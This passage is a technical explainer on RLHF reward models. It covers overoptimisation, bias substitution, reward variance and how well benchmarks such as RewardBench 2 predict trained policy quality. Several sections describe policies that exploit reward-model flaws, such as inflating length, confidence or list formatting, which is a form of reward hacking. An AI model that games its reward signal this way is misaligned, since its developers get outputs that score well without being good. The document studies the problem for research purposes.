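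This helps explain overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton demonstrated it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a simulated "true" reward in place of human judgement. When they optimised hard enough against a learned reward model, the true reward began to decline. Eisenstein and colleagues later found the same pattern with reward models trained on human preferences. They measured quality with a larger reward model trained on the same data and with a separate language model as judge. The separate judge's ratings showed more deterioration, so an evaluator trained on the same preferences can understate the damage.

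Theorists measure the damage by regret, the amount by which a policy's true reward falls short of the best achievable. In 2025, Fluri and colleagues proved that a low average error in the reward model does not in general guarantee low regret. This is because the average weights each error by how often the response occurs in the data, and optimisation changes those frequencies. In the example of the rare flawed response, if ordinary responses are worth 1 and the flawed response is worth 0, the average true reward falls from 0.9999 under the starting policy to 0.31 under the policy trained with β = 0.1.

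Monteiro Paes and colleagues do prove a guarantee for bounded scores and a fixed β. As the root-mean-square error of the scores on the starting policy's responses shrinks to zero, the best policy for the flawed scores earns nearly as much true reward as the best policy for the true reward under the same KL penalty. But the constant in their bound can be as large as exp(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest absolute score or true reward. With M = 1 and β = 0.1, that is almost 5 billion, so the error would have to be extremely small for the guarantee to be useful.

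### Fixing one bias can make another worse

Developers who notice that a policy exploits length can subtract a length penalty from its reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues tested the effects of such a penalty in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with a Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting.

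At the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became less informative. The chance that a correct answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes.

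Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation shifting from length to confidence. Part of the effect may have a simpler cause, which is that shorter answers have less room for caveats and intermediate facts. Either way, the penalty shortened answers as intended but made the policy worse.

They also prove that testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses can't rule this out. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction, true reward and test data, but different starting policies. Every possible test score is the same in all four, even one that uses the true reward of each test response. The correction succeeds in the first case, helps but shifts another bias in the second, shifts another bias without helping in the third, and overcorrects in the fourth. The theorem doesn't establish how common such cases are, but it does show that better labels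 or a more elaborate accuracy score can't solve the problem. Comparing the policies trained before and after the correction can distinguish the four outcomes if the developer also measures true quality and the other biases.

Pooling responses from different prompts can make a correction look better than it is. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method that adjusts scores for length after training. Across five reward models, it reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled responses to all the prompts in AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. But best-of-n chooses among responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four most recent reward models favoured shorter responses after the correction, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before.

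### Testing reward models where they disagree

Reward models agree on many random test pairs, so these pairs are an inefficient way to find out how the models differ. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, looked for disagreements instead. They collected five responses to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with ten reward models. For each of the 45 pairings of reward models, they took the ten response pairs on which the two models' score gaps differed most. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged these 450 response pairs. On a sample of 200, it agreed with the majority vote of three researchers 94.5% of the time.

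Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with the judge on 91.6% of its pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last at 24.9%, though it ranked much higher on RewardBench 2, a conventional test with fixed pairs. *Open Rubric System* found this model's family to be the strongest among open models that only output a score.

When two reward models prefer opposite responses, one of them must disagree with the judge, so the average result over all ten models should be close to 50%, and it is 49.9%. The last-placed model's 24.9% means that it disagreed with the judge on about three quarters of the pairs where it differed most sharply from the other nine. This doesn't mean that the model is usually wrong, because those pairs are little evidence of its accuracy on the many pairs where the models agree.

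Some of the disputes also seem to be about taste. In one published example, both responses correctly explain that lemmings don't commit mass suicide, and the judge preferred the more detailed one. The choice of pairs also depends on how the scores are scaled. Luo and colleagues rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1 over the whole dataset, so a few extreme scores can shrink a model's other score gaps. The range also includes differences between prompts, which the pairwise loss doesn't constrain.

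Disputed pairs can still be useful for training. Fine-tuning a reward model on 4,500 of them, labelled by the judge, raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 56.8% to 59.9%, although accuracy fell by 5.4 points in one of the six categories.

### How far fresh labels, ensembles and the KL penalty help

Developers can collect new labels on responses that the policy now writes or that best-of-n now selects, rather than keep relying on old pairs. To have a 95% chance of finding the 1-in-10,000 flaw, someone reading random responses would need to read about 30,000. If best-of-1,000 first selects from the same 30,000 responses, reading the 30 winners gives the same chance. Once an annotator has marked the flawed response as worse than an ordinary one, retraining can lower its score.

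However, new labels only correct the reward model's errors on the kinds of behaviour the current policy produces. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated robot to run, repeatedly collecting new comparisons of its behaviour. The more the robot trained between rounds of labelling, the better it became, but the worse the finished reward model was at training a new robot from scratch. They suspect that the better robot's data contained too few examples of bad behaviour. The labels were simulated, the task was simple, and a language model doesn't start from random behaviour as the new robot did. Still, a reward model that works for the policy it was trained alongside may fail for a different one.

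A reward model can also be less accurate on the high-scoring responses that a policy is trained to produce. According to McKinney and colleagues, Bai and colleagues found in their 2022 HH-RLHF work that their reward model predicted human preferences less well on pairs it scored more highly. An average over all test pairs hides this, so it makes sense to report accuracy separately for high-scoring responses.

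Ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, help when the models make different mistakes. Suppose one of five models overrates the flawed response by 1 point and the rest score it like any other response. The average error is 0.2 points, and with β = 0.1 the policy writes the response 0.07% of the time, compared with 69% if all five overrate it. When Eisenstein and colleagues used their largest reward models for best-of-n on Reddit summaries, the selected summaries beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time with a single model, 87.3% with five models that shared a pretraining seed, and 90% with five pretrained with different seeds.

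The ensembles didn't prevent errors that all their members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy for helpfulness with an ensemble, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the chosen and the rejected responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, the policy's true reward approaches what it would be with the models' average score, which includes any bias they share. The spread of scores within an ensemble doesn't reveal such a bias, because it shifts all the models' scores in the same way.

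Another possible warning sign is an unusual internal representation of a response in the network. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that responses which exploited the reward model had representations far from those of the starting policy's responses, while ordinary responses from the trained policy did not. GPT-4 classified responses as exploitative or not, so the result covers only exploits it could detect.

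The KL penalty limits the damage from every kind of error, including errors no one has noticed. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 in the earlier example cuts the flawed response's share from 69% to 1.5%. But the penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved, so raising β suppresses a rare, excellent response with the same high score just as much.

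## Whether more accurate reward models produce better language models

Developers usually choose the more accurate of two reward models. Researchers have tested whether this leads to better results by using many reward models and comparing the outcomes. Accuracy predicts best-of-n results fairly well, but for reinforcement learning it mostly separates bad reward models from decent ones.

### Ten reward models with different amounts of label noise

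Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preference data, after flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each reward model in turn as the truth and the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 combinations. A copy's accuracy was the share of RewardBench pairs that it ordered in the same way as the "true" model. To measure the quality of the resulting policy, they calculated how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

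(true reward using the copy − true reward at the start) / (true reward using the true model − true reward at the start).

For example, if the true reward starts at 1 and reaches 3 with the true model but only 2 with the copy, the policy has achieved half of the possible improvement.

Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this measure under best-of-n and 0.61 under Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. A correlation of 1 would mean that accuracy and the measure put the reward models in the same order, and 0 that the orders are unrelated. Wen and colleagues expected a weaker correlation for PPO because it changes the policy more aggressively. They also ran it without a KL penalty, which leaves more room for overoptimisation. Under both methods, reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies.

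To see why, they worked out what would happen if a reward model's errors were pure noise. Suppose that each score is the true reward plus independent noise, and that both follow bell curves, with variances v for the true reward and u for the noise. If selection then raises the average score by 1 point, the average true reward rises by v/(v + u). Wen and colleagues calculated numerically how this fraction depends on accuracy, but the relation simplifies to

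real share of the gain = cos²(π × accuracy).

At 75% accuracy, half of the gain in score is a gain in true reward, and at 90% accuracy about 90% of it is. If this model were right, accuracy would determine how well selection works, and the true reward would never fall as n grows.

The best-of-n results depended on which reward model was treated as the truth. With one, the true reward hardly dropped as n grew, but with another, it dropped noticeably for nearly all the copies, including some with similar accuracy. The errors in the second case were probably concentrated in the high-scoring responses that best-of-n selects, rather than being pure noise.

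The design may also make accuracy look like a better predictor of language model quality than it is. The ten reward models differed only in how many labels were wrong. Reward models used in practice also differ in their base models, training data and biases, so two with the same accuracy can make different mistakes.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, ran a test closer to practice. They used each of nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The language model first wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the response that the reward model scored highest became the chosen one, and a response from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. They then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and put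 the resulting models on Chatbot Arena, where people compared them without knowing which was which.

The final ratings ranged from 1216 for the model trained with Athene-RM-70B to 1172 for the one trained with Nemotron-4-340B, the largest of the nine reward models. On Chatbot Arena's scale, a model rated 44 points higher than another wins about 56% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a rating of 1178 without this training, so four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement.

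Frick and colleagues compared these ratings with a dozen measures of the reward models. Accuracy on individual human votes was the best predictor, with a correlation of up to 0.77. How well a reward model reproduced the overall ranking of 20 language models had almost no predictive value. A reward model can get such a ranking right even if it misjudges many individual pairs, because the mistakes partly cancel out, but training uses the individual judgements.

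A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories, such as maths or coding, predicted the ratings better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category during training.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings. All nine reward models had been picked from near the top of that benchmark, so the remaining differences in their scores may have come from noise or from tuning to its particular prompts. The result therefore doesn't show that accuracy on RewardBench is harmful, and a wider range of reward models could well have produced a positive correlation.

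The positive result is also uncertain. With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with true values from about 0.2 to 0.95, and it was the highest correlation among the many measures the researchers tried. They also tested only one base model and one training method, DPO. It used the reward models' scores only to rank responses, so the experiment couldn't detect any effect of the size of the score gaps.

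### Why closely spaced scores slow down training

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model can rank every response correctly and still be almost useless for reinforcement learning. This happens when reward variance is low, meaning that the policy's likely responses all get nearly the same score. The variance for a prompt is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses sampled independently from the policy.

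A simplified policy shows the mechanism. Suppose that each possible response y has its own adjustable number, θ(y), and that the policy writes it with a probability π(y) proportional to exp(θ(y)). If s̄ is the policy's average score, the derivative of that average with respect to θ(y) is

π(y) × (s(y) − s̄).

Squaring these derivatives and adding them up gives the squared length of the gradient. Because no probability is greater than 1,

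sum of π(y)² (s(y) − s̄)² ≤ sum of π(y) (s(y) − s̄)² = reward variance.

The gradient therefore can't be longer than the standard deviation of the scores. If the likely responses have almost equal scores, the policy hardly changes, even if the scores are in the right order.

A gradient that starts small might still grow quickly. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives are small too. Their theorem covers any policy that writes token by token in the usual way, with or without a KL penalty. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

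(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3).

Reducing the variance a thousandfold makes this minimum time ten times as long. The minimum applies to both the true reward and the reward model's own score. High variance doesn't guarantee fast progress, because training can take longer than the minimum. The proof assumes exact gradients and a very small learning rate, while real training estimates gradients from samples.

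The following example compares two reward models on three responses that the starting policy is equally likely to write.

| Response | True reward | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Good | 1 | 0.02 | 0.9 |

Model A orders all three pairs correctly, while model B ranks the fair response above the good one. The average true reward starts at 0.5. If the simplified policy follows the gradient without a KL penalty, training with model B raises the true reward to about 0.64, and training with model A takes more than ten times as long to reach that level. But once the poor response has become rare, training with model B slowly shifts the policy from the good response to the fair one, and the true reward falls back towards 0.5. With model A, the true reward keeps rising towards 1.

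Multiplying model A's scores by 50 would remove its disadvantage in this example, but rescaling may not be enough in practice. A reward model's scores can have a normal range overall but differ mostly between coherent text and gibberish, and only slightly among the responses that a competent policy writes. Rescaling also multiplies the noise in the estimated gradient, and the noise may be larger than the gradient itself. Razin and colleagues report that rescaling didn't change the pattern of results in their preliminary experiments.

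They also prove that an almost completely inaccurate reward model can train a policy quickly. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses, and a reward model gives one excellent response by far the highest score but ranks all the others in reverse order. Only the 999 pairs that include the excellent response, out of 499,500, are in the right order, so accuracy is 0.2%. Reinforcement learning can still quickly make the excellent response more likely if the policy already writes it occasionally. Best-of-n with this reward model would return the worst sample whenever the excellent response was not among the n. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, because best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores.

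### Training with a perfectly accurate reward model

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five new reward models with the pairwise loss and varied the share of prompts whose training pairs came from the policy (on-policy pairs). The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback. They built a sixth model by shrinking the gaps between the true scores while keeping their order. They then put all the models' scores on the same scale.

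| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy training pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Correct order, reduced gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
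| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that needs less computation than PPO. Training on the perfectly accurate reward model with reduced gaps raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. During the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the learned reward models also raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward directly.

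Across the six imperfect or altered reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the rise in true reward after one pass, and the average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. Accuracy alone correlated negatively, at −0.28 on the policy's own responses and −0.51 on UltraFeedback responses. These negative correlations are largely due to the perfectly accurate model with reduced gaps, which the researchers built to be slow. They note that other sets of reward models can give a different relationship.

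The advantage of high variance also shrank with longer training. With the learned reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models typically reached a given true reward while staying closer to their starting point. Variance therefore seems to matter most for how fast a policy improves early on, and accuracy for how far it can improve before overoptimisation begins. Since developers often stop after a few passes, both matter in practice.

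Razin and colleagues also used four released reward models to train several Pythia and Llama models. The best reward model differed between language models, because a reward model's scores can vary widely across one language model's responses and only slightly across another's. RM-Gemma-2B's scores had the highest variance for every language model, and training with it produced the largest increases in its own score. But it was inaccurate, so these increases didn't carry over to the true reward.

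### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* tests the accuracy of a much larger collection of reward models. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) wrote or collected its 1,865 prompts, most of which are unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six categories, the reward model has to score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

To check whether benchmark scores predict performance in use, the researchers used 113 reward models for best-of-16 sampling on seven tests of maths, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result, and scores in the maths category predicted maths and coding results especially well. All the responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak language model. The researchers chose it because stronger models got so many of their 16 answers right that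 the choice of reward model made little difference. The correlation would probably be lower for a language model that already does well.

The results for reinforcement learning were different. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same language model with 17 of their own reward models. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
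|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage, trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the nine matched reward models, benchmark scores differed by up to 19 points but PPO results by only 1.2. The correlation between the two was −0.26, which can't be distinguished from zero with only nine models. The best PPO result came from a reward model that scored 55.6 on the benchmark. Malik and colleagues reported the best saved version of the policy from each run, which may hide differences that appear later in training, when optimizing against a weaker reward model starts to make the policy worse.

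The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores also gave the best results in best-of-16, but PPO with them barely improved the policy. They were trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy and the other reward models belonged to the Tulu family, which starts from the same pretrained Llama model but had different training afterwards. Mismatched prompts did less damage than this difference in starting models. In those runs, the reward models were trained only on the Skywork preference data, while PPO used prompts from the Tulu data.

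It isn't clear why lineage matters so much. The policy may drift towards text that a reward model from another family scores badly. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour responses from their own base model, so lineage does affect scores. Low reward variance on the policy's responses could also play a part, but they didn't measure it. Differences in reward scale could contribute too, because they change how strongly the KL penalty restrains the policy. They reran these reward models with β about a third smaller and found the same drop, but this change wouldn't correct a large difference in scale or one in the opposite direction.

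These results also show how much a correlation depends on which reward models are included. Benchmark scores have a correlation of 0.72 with PPO results over all 17 reward models, but 0.21 without the worst one, which scored 6.1. A benchmark can therefore look like a good predictor of training results because it identifies reward models that no developer would use. This problem doesn't account for the best-of-16 result for the three Llama-based reward models, which ranked highest in both accuracy and best-of-16.

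Scores on RewardBench 2, a harder benchmark, also didn't reflect the effect of lineage, nor did scores on three other sets of test pairs. Across the 17 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.97 with scores on the original RewardBench. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

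### Testing the gaps between equally good answers

The sixth category of RewardBench 2, Ties, tests margins as well as order. Each of its 102 prompts has several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model passes the order part if every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one. It passes the margin part if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. The category score combines the two parts.

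Suppose a reward model gives two correct answers, "red" and "green", 5 and 1.5 points, and a wrong answer, "beige", 1 point. It ranks both correct answers above the wrong one, but "red" leads "green" by 3.5 points while "green" leads "beige" by only 0.5. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the best policy would multiply the odds of "red" over "green" by 33 and the odds of "green" over "beige" by only 1.6, so training would mostly teach the policy to say "red". Scores of 5, 4.5 and 1 would keep the correct answers on top and closer to each other than to the wrong one, so training would teach the policy to avoid "beige".

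The result of this test depends only on the relative spacing of the scores, not on their offset or scale. Reinforcement learning uses this spacing, but ordinary accuracy doesn't measure it.

Ties scores correlated less with best-of-16 results than scores in most other categories did. This is expected, because best-of-16 does not depend on the spacing between scores, and none of the seven tests measured whether the policy could still give varied answers. No one has tested whether a high Ties score leads to better policies after PPO. Training data had a large effect on Ties scores. A reward model based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4 when trained on Tulu data, 56.0 on Skywork data and 87.6 on both.

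### Training for more than one pass

The RewardBench 2 experiments also suggest that the usual single pass through the preference data is not always best. For eight of the 18 combinations of base model and data, the top reward model had trained for two passes. The effect of the second pass depended on the learning rate. The table shows benchmark scores for reward models trained from Tulu 3 8B SFT on Tulu data.

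| Learning rate | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

At the highest learning rate, each additional pass lowered the score. Training for three passes instead of one also reduced the average best-of-16 result from 51.5 to 48.0. The PPO result fell only from 60.7 to 60.2, so the plateau included even a reward model that had clearly trained for too long.

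Even where a second pass improves the ranking, it may make the margins less trustworthy, because they keep growing during training.

### Evidence from 2026

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also reports correlations with later results, but from far fewer reward models. It contains 2,830 questions from different users, along with what each user wanted from an answer. Both responses in a pair are of good general quality, but the rejected one ignores the user's wishes. The researchers used six released reward models to improve Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, by best-of-16 and by PPO without a KL penalty. A larger language model judged how well the answers met the users' wishes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The small model averaged 0.136 before training.

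| Reward model | Average accuracy | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

Accuracy on Ma and colleagues' benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-16 results and 0.37 with PPO results. They conclude that this accuracy reliably predicts how a reward model will steer a policy, mainly because two earlier personalised benchmarks did worse. But with only six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The large number of test pairs makes each model's accuracy figure precise but doesn't make up for the small number of models.

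The least accurate reward model, InternLM2-1.8B, came second under both methods. Leaving it out would raise the correlations to 0.70 and 0.90, so whether the benchmark looks weak or excellent depends largely on one reward model. PPO also made the policy worse with two of the reward models. There was no KL penalty, so this may reflect overoptimisation more than how well the reward models capture personal preferences.

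In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 reward-model setups on how well they adapt to requests for different styles. They didn't check whether reward models that score well produce better policies, which they list as a limitation. Their benchmark still helps show how to measure accuracy.

### What to measure besides accuracy

Testing a reward model on pairs of responses from the policy itself is an obvious addition to a fixed benchmark. Razin and colleagues compared five reward models and found that the one trained without any of these on-policy pairs was the most accurate on UltraFeedback responses (76.2%) but the least accurate on the policy's own (58.7%). Reward models with this pattern trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation.

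Wen and colleagues found less support for on-policy testing. Replacing the RewardBench responses with the policy's own lowered the correlation between accuracy and best-of-n results from 0.75 to 0.64. For PPO, the correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.65, which is within the margin of error. The difference probably comes from how the two groups made their reward models. If reward models differ only in how noisy their training labels were, those trained on noisier labels will do worse on any responses, so the source of the test pairs matters little. The source matters more when the models have learned from different kinds of responses, as released reward models usually have.

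How informative accuracy was also depended on the quality of the test responses. It was most informative for PPO when the chosen responses were among the best and the rejected ones were average, and for best-of-n when the chosen responses were average and the rejected ones were poor. This is probably because PPO moves the policy further towards high-scoring responses, so the reward model has to tell good responses from very good ones. Test prompts should also resemble those the policy will be used on. Under best-of-n, accuracy on maths had a correlation of 0.61 with results on maths, compared with at most 0.34 for accuracy in other categories.

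Pairwise accuracy alone doesn't determine how often a reward model picks the best of several responses, so testing several responses per prompt gives a better idea of how well it will choose. The best scalar reward model in Zhou and Li's tests ordered 70.0% of pairs correctly but gave the right response the highest score out of four only 49.2% of the time. With the same pairwise accuracy, it would have picked the right response 34% of the time if the three comparisons for each choice had been independent, and 70% of the time if they had always succeeded or failed together.

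The benefit for predicting policy quality is smaller. When Wen and colleagues used five responses per prompt instead of two, the correlation between accuracy and results rose from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. When the number of annotator comparisons was fixed, adding responses instead of prompts helped for best-of-n but not clearly for PPO. Calibration error predicted the results much less well than accuracy did, with a correlation of only 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO.

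The spread of scores is the easiest of these measurements to make because it needs no labels. A developer can sample several responses to each training prompt from the current policy, calculate the variance of their scores within each prompt, and average over prompts. Pooling responses to different prompts would wrongly count differences in offset as spread. To compare reward models, the developer has to put their scores on a common scale. The result applies only to the policy that was sampled, so the developer has to repeat the measurement when the policy changes substantially.

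Noise and bias can spread out scores just as real differences in quality can, so a large spread isn't a goal in itself. Razin and colleagues suggest that training reward models to produce larger margins might help, but the best way to increase useful variance is still an open question. A reward model with accurate, well-spread scores could still fail for reasons these measurements miss, as the Llama-based reward models did, and nobody has established why they failed. A short trial run with each candidate is therefore still worth doing. It should include an independent measure of quality and last long enough to show whether an early lead turns into overoptimisation.
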